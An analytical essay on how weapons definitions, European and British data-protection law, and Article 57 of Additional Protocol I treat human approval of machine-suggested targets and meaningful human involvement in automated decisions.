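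In November 2026, the Review Conference gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument and asked it to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. For now, the Group's definition is not binding on any state. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. The outcome is closer to what the United States had asked for than to what Austria wanted, although Russia did not get the discussion-only mandate it wanted either.

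### Six hard cases

No official body has ruled on most of these cases, so the table gives the most natural reading of each definition.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | The Group's text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves one target that software has cued | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| The weapon fires unless someone vetoes within one second | Autonomous, and operator-supervised only if the veto can work in time | Autonomous | Inside |
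| A person approves a group of targets | Semi-autonomous if the operator selected that specific group | Depends on whether the person knew the individual targets | Outside for a particular formation, inside for a category |
| A gun sight times the shot while the shooter holds the trigger | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Probably outside |
| A Patriot battery goes from manual to automatic | Becomes operator-supervised in use, but needs an exemption or review in either mode | Becomes autonomous | Inside in automatic, disputable in manual |
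| Vehicle active protection | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review if operator-supervised | Autonomous | Probably inside |

A weapon with a one-second veto is autonomous under all three definitions because it fires if the person does nothing. It may not qualify as operator-supervised. Choosing between two keys takes about 0.35 seconds in good laboratory conditions, which leaves 0.65 seconds to look at the evidence. That is enough for an operator who has already decided to say no, but one who still has to identify the target will probably be too late to prevent the first shot. If the target is an airliner, that shot alone does unacceptable damage.

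Approving a group is harder to classify. If an officer marks 12 vehicles on a screen and tells a weapon to attack them in whatever order it selects, the officer has determined a specific group, so the attack falls outside the Group's definition. If the officer instead approves "all armoured vehicles in this valley", the weapon determines which objects belong to the category, and the definition applies. Both approvals might be a single click on a shaded area of the console, so an investigator would need to know whether the officer had seen 12 particular vehicles or only a category and a boundary.

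With some rifle sights, the shooter marks a target and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the round when the barrel is aligned. The sight controls the timing, but the shooter chose the target and can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger. The Directive lists the timing of fire among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. Under the ICRC's 2021 explanation, it could matter that the shooter doesn't know exactly when the shot will come, though the uncertainty is small if the shooter is looking at the target. In den Bosch's proposal on the moment of engagement, taken literally, might have brought these sights within the Group's definition.

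The answer changes if the sight fires at any matching object that crosses the line of aim while the trigger is down, because the shooter has then given permission in advance and the machine selects the target. Even with a marked target, the shooter can't stop the shot after a certain point. Someone who sees a child step into the line of fire needs about a fifth of a second to cancel a movement, and may need longer to release a trigger they are already holding.

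Vehicle active protection is the only case in the table where the threat itself can leave too little time for a person to approve or veto the response. Czechia asked the Group to avoid a definition that automatically covered such defences. The agreed emphasis on capability makes them hard to exclude, but a state could argue that intercepting a grenade is not engaging a target with lethal force. That argument is weak if the interceptor's fragments can kill a soldier walking beside the vehicle. Including these defences in the definition would not ban them, and they fit the ICRC's proposed limits because a grenade in flight is a military object.

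### One Patriot battery, two modes

Patriot is hard to classify under any definition that sorts weapons into types, because switching modes removes the operator's approval without changing the hardware. The Directive partly addresses this. An operator who approves each target is using the battery semi-autonomously, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not apply to a system that also has an autonomous mode. A new weapon like Patriot would therefore need a senior review unless it qualified under the exemption for defending occupied sites. This is a good rule because the review happens before anyone knows which mode a crew will choose in war.

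Under the ICRC's definition, a Patriot battery is an autonomous weapon when it selects and engages targets by itself, but not when a person chooses the target. The Group's text is less clear. In den Bosch said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and a Patriot in manual mode is still capable of engaging without intervention. But if the operator determines the specific target, the exclusion seems to apply to that attack. The best way to reconcile these points is to treat Patriot as an autonomous weapon system and a particular manual engagement as a use that falls outside the definition.

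Modes can also vary by type of target. A crew might set the battery to automatic against ballistic missiles, where time is shortest, and keep manual approval for aircraft. The computer's classification of a track then determines whether a person has to approve the shot. If the computer mistakes a friendly jet for a ballistic missile, the battery can fire on it without the human approval that was meant to catch such errors. The risk is real, since a false missile track led to the loss of an American F/A-18 in 2003.

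A log of mode changes would therefore provide little information about human control unless it also recorded how the system had classified each track. Whoever chose the settings has made an important decision about every later target, including those the computer will misclassify.

### Should an empty approval count?

An air-defence gun could be built to fire unless its operator vetoes the shot within one second, or to fire only if the operator approves the shot within one second. The first version is autonomous under all three definitions and the second is not. Yet if the operator always says yes, both will fire at the same targets, because they behave differently only when the operator doesn't answer in time.

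That difference is valuable and easy to check. An inspector can connect the gun to a simulated target, withhold approval and see whether it fires. The result does not depend on how tired the operator is or what they are thinking. An agreement between rival states needs such a test, especially when they will not open their software to each other. Türkiye, for instance, insisted that nobody should read the Group's report as requiring states to share source code. Defenders of a formal test can also point out, as France did, that the law of war still applies to weapons outside the definition.

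But if the test is only whether a person intervenes before the strike, a state can avoid restrictions on autonomous weapons by adding a button. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are true, a 20-second check that a target is male would pass. The December draft included a request for states to take measures against automation bias in autonomous weapons, but the people most exposed to that bias are those who approve a machine's suggestions, and their systems mostly fall outside the definition. Australia said in August that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon.

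The alternative is to count an approval only if the person would probably have refused a wrong suggestion. An armed force could test its own staff for this by planting 10 wrong suggestions in an exercise and passing any reviewer who catches at least four. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would fail about once in 1,000 exercises, and one who catches only 5% would pass about as rarely. Ten planted errors are enough to separate very careful reviewers from very careless ones, as long as catching one error doesn't change the chance of catching another and reviewers behave as they would in war.

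Reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder, and planting false targets in a live list could get people killed. A foreign inspector is unlikely to see either the exercise or the list. The result would also apply only to the reviewer and workload tested. If one shift checked the machine's suggestions and the next approved them all without checking, the same weapon would count as autonomous only during the second shift. A state therefore could not declare how many autonomous weapons it owned, and other states could not verify the number.

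The formal test is the better way to decide which weapons an agreement covers, because states need a boundary that both sides can check. But passing it shows only that the weapon waits for a person. States could also count an approval as intervention only if the console shows the evidence behind the suggestion and leaves a minimum time to examine it. An inspector could test both features with a simulated target, without having to judge what the operator was thinking. A one-second approval would then fail, but an approval from a reviewer who had ten minutes and never opened the file would still pass.

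## When does civil law treat a suggestion as an automated decision?

Staff at banks, employers and public offices also approve what software proposes, and European data protection law has rules for approvals that involve no real judgement. These rules do not govern weapons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to activities outside the scope of Union law, or to what member states do under the Union's common foreign and security policy. The article that sets these limits does not name defence, but a recital in the law's preamble gives national security as an example of an activity outside the scope of Union law. Article 2(3) of the Union's AI Act explicitly excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations set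 aside people's data rights where national security or defence requires it.

An air-defence crew or a targeting office would therefore fall largely outside these laws. But the courts and regulators who apply them have had to decide how much a person has to do before an approval counts, a question the weapons definitions leave open.

### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a general ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes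 it necessary, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Regulators decided early that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click on every result, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must weigh up the recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and they should not apply it routinely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers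 must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. If they routinely agree with it and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is therefore lawful, but the organisation needs other evidence that reviewers considered each result.

In the simplest cases, no human takes part in the decision. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the Dutch regulator found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions*, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed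 and, in a news report carried by Euronext, denies ever automating permanent removals.

An Amsterdam appeal court had decided a closer case in April 2023. Uber said its staff had reviewed the evidence before it deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, but the court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

### A credit score that decided the loan

In the SCHUFA case, one company ran the software and someone at another made the formal decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but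 kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. As for effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, the CJEU concluded that producing it was already a decision.

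The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would merely have helped prepare it, and would not owe OQ the explanation that people can demand when a decision is automated. The bank might owe her one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A similar gap could arise if an officer who approves a target cannot explain the software's suggestion, and the unit that runs the software says it only gave advice.

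The judgment gives less guidance on how much reliance is too much. The CJEU didn't examine how bank employees used the scores, because the Wiesbaden court had already said in its question that lenders drew "strongly" on them. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, notes that the ruling depends on that court's description, and finds it less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions are met. The judgment sets no percentage and leaves open what would happen if an employee read every file closely and still refused nearly everyone with a low score.

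Austria's public employment service used software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers had the final say on what support each person received. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, applying SCHUFA, held that the advisers' formal role did not by itself rule out an automated decision. A lower court had to establish whether the estimate largely determined the advisers' decisions.

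The CJEU returned to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

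### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the European Union and later replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can also specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

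Since 5 February 2026, the Act has made automated decisions easier to use. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still restricted. For other data, an organisation can generally either involve a human meaningfully or automate the decision and let the person affected challenge it.

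The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the person involved should review every decision while they can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Checking a sample of decisions is not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before it produces a decision about anyone. These criteria require more human involvement than the usual defence of an autonomous weapon, which is that people chose the types of target in advance. The guidance is not yet law, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

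The ICO treats simple rules differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, a person has made the decision and the card terminal only applies it. A lettings platform that analyses a tenant's payment history and behaviour makes its own evaluation. A naval gun set to fire at anything that approaches the ship within a certain range of speeds resembles the terminal, and software that marks people as suspected militants resembles the lettings platform. But the gun's rule is less dependable than the shop's, because a friendly aircraft can also match it.

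Recruitment shows how the test works when a person makes the final choice. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it spoke to believed their software only supported decisions, since managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In its case study, the software rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager can read everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

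Average review times would hide this. Suppose a manager has four hours for 200 applicants and spends six minutes on each of 30 green candidates, two minutes on each of 20 amber ones, and the remaining 20 minutes on 150 red ones. The average is 72 seconds per applicant, but each red candidate gets eight seconds. The manager has made real decisions about some applicants and left the rest to the software. Data protection law can treat the two groups differently because it applies to each decision separately.

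The UK has a much weaker test for its intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The manager who glances at red candidates clearly has that opportunity, so under this test the decision would not be entirely automated. Parliament put both tests in the same section of the Act, and the one for the intelligence services is close to the formal test in the weapons talks.

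### A letter from the Australian tax office

An Australian court, by contrast, doubted whether a decision without human thought is a decision at all. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich received a letter from the tax office saying that he could settle his debt by paying about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered information into a program that generated letters from a template, and had not intended the letter to waive the interest.

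In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automation and that any reasonable reader would have taken the letter for a decision.

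Under the majority's rule, there may be no decision to enforce or challenge, which can leave people worse off than the gap the CJEU wanted to close. Several Australian statutes avoid the problem by deeming a computer's output to be an official's decision. A careless approval of a strike would probably still count as a decision under the ruling. The tax official never meant to waive the interest, whereas an officer who clicks "approve" means the strike to go ahead, even if the only reason is that the software proposed it. That approval would meet *Pintarich*'s requirement of a conclusion in someone's mind, even if the conclusion was a poor one.

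### How to measure reliance

No court has set out a single test, but SCHUFA and the British guidance can be combined into a two-part test. The first part is how strongly the outcome follows the software's output. The second is whether the person had the authority, information and time to depart from it.

For the first part, the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores almost always led to refusal is not quite enough, because a bank might also refuse most applicants with adequate scores. Let *r*₁ be the share of applicants with low scores whom a bank refuses, and *r*₀ the share it refuses among those with adequate scores. If *r*₁ is 97% and *r*₀ is 12%, a low score goes with a rise of 85 percentage points in the chance of refusal. A very cautious bank might have the same *r*₁ but an *r*₀ of 90%. The difference is then only seven points, so the score hardly matters.

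Even the difference *r*₁ − *r*₀ can exaggerate reliance, because the score and the employee's decision may both reflect the same unpaid debts. A better measure compares employees' decisions with those they would make without the software. If the first bank hid the scores from some employees and they still refused 70% of similar low-scoring applicants, the score would account for about 27 of the 97 percentage points. An armed force could run the same test in an exercise by giving some analysts the files without the suggestions.

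The second part is necessary because someone can have good reasons to agree with software nearly every time. A reviewer needs authority, information and time, and any two are of little use without the third. Authority requires more than a "reject" button, because an analyst who can approve with a click but must justify each refusal to a superior has much less of it. The reviewer also needs information beyond the software's conclusion, preferably from a source the software has not used. The British guidance sets no minimum review time, but the ICO faulted employers who could not show how they kept managers from relying on scores when applications piled up.

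The manager with the red candidates had all three, at least formally, but still made no real decision about them. The ICO's test therefore also depends on what the person did. Opportunity alone is enough only under the rule for the intelligence services.

### One second and ten minutes

Suppose a program marks a vehicle in drone video as a rocket launcher and prompts an officer to approve an attack. The officer sees a box around the vehicle and a label, and the prompt expires after one second. Another officer gets the same suggestion but has ten minutes to answer, can watch video from a different drone that the program has not analyzed, and can refuse without giving reasons. Each officer has approved 199 of the last 200 suggestions, and neither attacks anything the program has not suggested.

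The two cases look the same on the first part of the test, since the outcome follows the suggestion 99.5% of the time in both. They differ on the second part. The first officer has the authority to refuse but no information beyond the label, and just choosing between two keys takes about a third of the one second available. The second officer can notice that the supposed launcher is a lorry carrying pipes.

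| Standard | One second, label only | Ten minutes, independent video |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | The suggestion is probably the decision | Probably the officer's decision, if the video could change it |
| British general test | Solely automated | Meaningful involvement, if the officer studies the video |
| British test for intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Not entirely automated |
| *Pintarich* majority | Probably the officer's decision | The officer's decision |

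Small changes can reverse these results. If the first officer had been watching the vehicle for 20 minutes and had seen it fire, one second would be enough to confirm a judgement the officer had already made. If the second officer received 40 suggestions at once, ten minutes would leave only 15 seconds for each. If the officer never opened the video, the British regulator would presumably see the same rubber-stamping as in recruitment, however much time the console had allowed.

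### Where the comparison fails

Much of the protection in civil law comes after the decision. Under the British rules, the person affected can learn about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Uber can restore a driver's account and a bank can reconsider a loan, although neither fully makes up for the lost income or the missed purchase. A person killed in a strike cannot contest the suggestion, so human involvement beforehand matters much more than it does in lending, where a later human review can still correct most mistakes.

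Under the British rules for police, a force may withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision, for reasons such as national security, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. That is a sensible compromise for something like a travel restriction, which officers can lift the next day. A later review cannot undo an attack, though it can improve the next decision.

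Secrecy is also harder to deal with in war. SCHUFA would not reveal its weights, but under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a court can examine trade secrets on the customer's behalf. An armed force cannot warn people that it is considering them as targets, and disclosing how it found them could expose its sources. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the files, but the people named in them could not point out errors, as OQ tried to do.

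Civil and weapon decisions differ most in the harm that delay causes. A bank can leave an application open for a week while an employee checks it, usually with little harm to anyone but the applicant. A ship's captain with half a minute left can't wait like that, and a tank crew facing a grenade from 100 metres has no time for any review. The civil test would correctly classify the tank's response as automated, but requiring a person to examine each case first would leave the crew to be hit. Software that puts people on target lists is much closer to the civil cases. Like a credit agency, it evaluates individuals from data about them, and an analyst can usually take ten minutes to check a name without leaving anyone exposed to incoming fire.

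## What does the law of war require of the person who approves?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to an officer who approves a machine's suggestion just as it does to one who found the target unaided. It doesn't mention software and sets no minimum time for a review, but four of its duties bear on approval:

- Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise protect it.
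- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect disproportionate civilian harm.
- Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

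An attacker who skips a check cannot make up for it by passing the proportionality test. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality.

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. Customary law still binds them, and it develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. Sari counts the duty to verify as customary. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) thinks it is probably customary in both civil wars and wars between states. The presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian is more contested. The United States long denied that it was customary law, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are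 protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### Who plans or decides

When states drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now read them more broadly. According to Sari, the British manual holds everyone responsible, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, as long as the person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An analyst who can reject a suggested name has that discretion, and so does a sailor who can withhold approval for a launch.

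A commander could remove most of the analysts' legal duty by ordering them to approve every name above a certain score. The commander would then have decided on those attacks and would have to verify the targets. An analyst who learned that one of the men named was a schoolteacher with no part in the fighting would still have to try to stop the attack.

Whoever approves a target relies heavily on other people's work, with or without artificial intelligence. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and estimated that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of targeting. The law allows this reliance, but the person who approves needs some reason to think the work is good.

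### What "feasible" means, and how sure is sure enough

An early ICRC draft said that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military objectives. The United Kingdom objected that this absolute duty was unrealistic, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". An attacker who hits the wrong target has therefore not necessarily broken the rule.

Several states have defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's account, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which may include delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or enemy targets that escape. The law has no rule for weighing these against each other, so people can easily disagree about the result. But a check that takes a few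 seconds, has no other disadvantage and often catches errors is feasible on any reading.

Courts judge attackers by what a reasonable commander could have believed at the time, without relying on facts discovered later. The inquiry can include information the commander never read, so an officer cannot improve their legal position by leaving a file unopened. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it said that commanders decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them.

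States also disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says attackers must seek more information even if the doubt is slight, which critics consider impossible in war. Sari collects the national standards:

| State | Standard for attacking |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
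| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that no fixed threshold of certainty can work, because the certainty required depends on both the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. Sari agrees. A flexible standard is sensible for a captain who may lose the ship by waiting, but it makes it harder to show afterwards that an attacker was not sure enough.

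An analyst can be sure enough about a target without having checked enough. An analyst who is 90% sure that a man is a fighter meets Norway's standard. But if two minutes with another source would expose half of the remaining errors, and the delay would do no harm, an analyst who approves without checking that source has not done everything feasible.

### The four parts of verification

Sari breaks verification down into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other findings concern. He calls the last of these individuation. His examples are autonomous weapons, but the same elements can be applied to a person who approves suggestions:

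| Element | What a machine can supply | What remains for the person, if there is time |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensor data, records and matches between them | Noticing what is missing and looking for another source |
| Assessing reliability | A confidence score, if testers have compared such scores with the truth | Asking whether the data are current and whether the tests resembled this situation |
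| Legal characterisation | A match with a category that people have defined as lawful | Deciding whether the category is lawful and whether this target really belongs in it now |
| Individuation | Recognition and continuous tracking | Confirming that this is still the same person or object |

How far the person approving can trust the machine's contribution depends partly on what the machine looks for. Harpy, the Israeli weapon that dives on radars, looks for the signal of a hostile radar, which is what makes the object a target. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises targets by their appearance. If such a weapon searched an area for rocket launchers, it would have to rely on visual features that a lorry might share. Software that rates people from large collections of data also relies on indirect signs, since no database entry is the same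 as fighting for an armed group.

A target can match the intelligence on file even when that intelligence is out of date. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, a Völkerrechtsblog post, cites a New York Times report on internal American investigations, which suggested that outdated data had caused the school to be identified as a military base. The internal report blamed human error and said the technology was not at fault. The Völkerrechtsblog post questions whether the two can be separated so easily, because software shapes how people process intelligence.

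The Defense Department had made no official statement by mid-July, and these accounts do not establish that software proposed the school. Outdated data could also have misled a person working by hand. Either way, approving a target once is not enough. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian manuals require forces to keep reassessing a listed target until they attack it.

### Can an officer verify a target before the weapon has found it?

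An officer can, in principle, complete all four elements when approving one suggested target, because there is a particular target to examine, but cannot do so in the same way when sending out a weapon to search for targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people must judge whether attacks are lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to machine processes. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which the weapon will operate, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, place and duration.

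Sari argues that attackers cannot fully meet the duty to verify targets when they activate the weapon. Article 57 requires them to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or objects. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle under the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. At activation there is no particular vehicle to examine, so the weapon has to complete the verification later.

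The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can estimate the harm to people near a target before knowing where the target is. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. The armed force can automate the assessment, though current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or it can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which makes the weapon much less useful.

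Sari concludes that the ICRC must either say that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, a position it does not take, or accept that machines may perform some legal assessments. The choice is less stark than that, because a commander can sometimes make the assessment in advance. If the commander knows that every radar transmitting in a patch of sea belongs to an enemy warship, whichever one the weapon picks will be a lawful target. The ICRC's limits are meant to produce such situations. But the commander's knowledge can become outdated while the weapon is in the air. If a neutral warship sails into the area, the weapon may be the only thing able to detect it, and Sari's argument is then hard to answer.

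### May people leave legal judgements to a machine?

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual holds that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons. A weapon therefore doesn't have to make legal determinations, and a person may use one that determines facts, such as whether an object matches its target profile. The person must not use it if they expect excessive civilian harm.

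The ICRC agrees that the law binds people and that machines may carry out technical tasks. The disagreement is about how much people can build into a machine beforehand of the judgement on a particular target. The ICRC's case is strongest for attacks on people, whose status can change in the seconds before a strike. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, but he may still match a target profile based on his uniform.

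Sari comes closer to the American position. He points out that Article 57 specifies who must verify targets, but not what instruments they may use. In his view, a machine that holds fire when its confidence falls below a set level is applying the rule of doubt, and the question is whether it does so well enough. But he thinks the duty requires a person's involvement, other things being equal, if that person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine.

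This is a better test than asking whether a human took part, because it depends on the errors the human would prevent. Adding an approver who accepts every suggestion therefore does not help a commander meet the duty. But to apply the test, armed forces would have to know how often their reviewers catch mistakes at their actual working speed, and few have published such data.

The dispute about delegation also matters for decision-support systems. A person formally decides, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person may become a "passive approver". Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and overlooked the legal risks of decision support. They are right that it deserves more attention. An analyst with time to check a suggestion can feasibly do much more than a sailor facing a missile,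 so Article 57 requires more of the analyst.

### A missile seconds from the ship

Suppose a sailor has to approve fire at a missile six seconds from the hull. Defensive fire still counts as an attack, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". But a missile in flight is a military objective by nature, so it is easy to classify legally. The radar gathers the information, and the gun's computer checks the object's course and speed. The sailor has no time to find another source, and waiting for one could mean losing the ship.

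In these circumstances, a glance at the screen may be everything that is feasible. Article 57 also has a separate clause requiring "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air. The ICRC's 1987 commentary describes this as slightly less demanding than the feasibility standard.

Most of the useful precautions, such as getting civilian flight schedules and marking safe zones for automatic fire, come before the sailor's six seconds begin. A captain who took none of them and left the gun in automatic mode beside a busy airport could not use the six-second limit as an excuse.

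Time pressure excuses only the checks there isn't time to make. On the Vincennes, the captain's air-defence adviser could have glanced at his own console to check the false report that the airliner was descending. That check was feasible even with less than a minute left, though stress may explain why he didn't make it.

### A list of suspected fighters

Suppose an office receives 100 suggested names a day, 10 of them wrong, and none of the people on the list is about to attack. Wolf illustrates this kind of work with the reports about Lavender, without vouching for their accuracy. According to those reports, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a threshold as a target. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a listed person reached home.

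Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions applies at every stage of targeting. Someone decides that members of a group are lawful targets, chooses to use software instead of slower human analysis, and chooses the features it uses to classify people. Analysts then review the names, and operators have to identify and locate each person before an attack. A mistake at one stage can undo careful work at another. For example, lawyers may classify a factory correctly, but the pilot may then bomb a different one. In 1999 NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

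The analyst's approval is only one of the decisions involved. Whoever sets the rating threshold also makes one, because a higher threshold would generally put fewer civilians on the list but miss more fighters. An analyst reviewing a single name may not know what the threshold is.

A 20-second check that the person is male would add very little. Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack. The reported procedure added the software's suggestion, so the case for each attack would have rested almost entirely on the program. Even if a sample showed that the program was right 90% of the time, the analyst would not know which names were wrong. Denmark's manual is a much better model for this work because it calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other.

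Spending ten minutes on each of the 100 names would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, which three analysts could cover in eight-hour shifts. If this check caught half of the errors, it would remove five wrongly listed people every day. It might also save their family members, since an attack on someone at home can kill everyone in the house. The check looks feasible, since an armed force that can carry out dozens of strikes a day can presumably find three analysts.

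The software may still be useful for verification. Wolf quotes Schmitt as saying that an analyst could do the same work by hand, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively. A program that assembles the evidence in seconds could leave the analyst more time to question it, unless the commander uses all the time saved to approve more names.

### Urgency that the organisation created

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that a party cannot deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions. On this view, the armed force as a whole cannot argue that nothing more was feasible because its analyst was given only 20 seconds per name. The analyst could argue this, and the phrase "in the circumstances at the time", taken alone, seems to support it.

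This is the better reading of Article 57, because the duty also binds those who plan. The people who set the daily target and the number of reviewers had weeks or months to choose differently. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a United Nations war crimes tribunal similarly said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. The lack of time may therefore excuse the analyst without excusing the commander who caused it.

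The military reply is that delay also leads to deaths. A fighter who survives because analysts were still checking his file may later kill someone. Wolf accepts that these deaths count, and Sari warns that human checks can slow targeting until the military advantage has almost disappeared.

A rough calculation shows when this reply is convincing. Let *w* be the share of names that are wrong, *b* the share of those errors that a check catches, and *c* the number of civilian lives saved by each error caught. Let *r* be the number of people that a real fighter kills per day, and *t* the delay in days. If the check never rejects a real fighter, it saves more lives than it costs when

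*wbc* > (1 − *w*)*rt*

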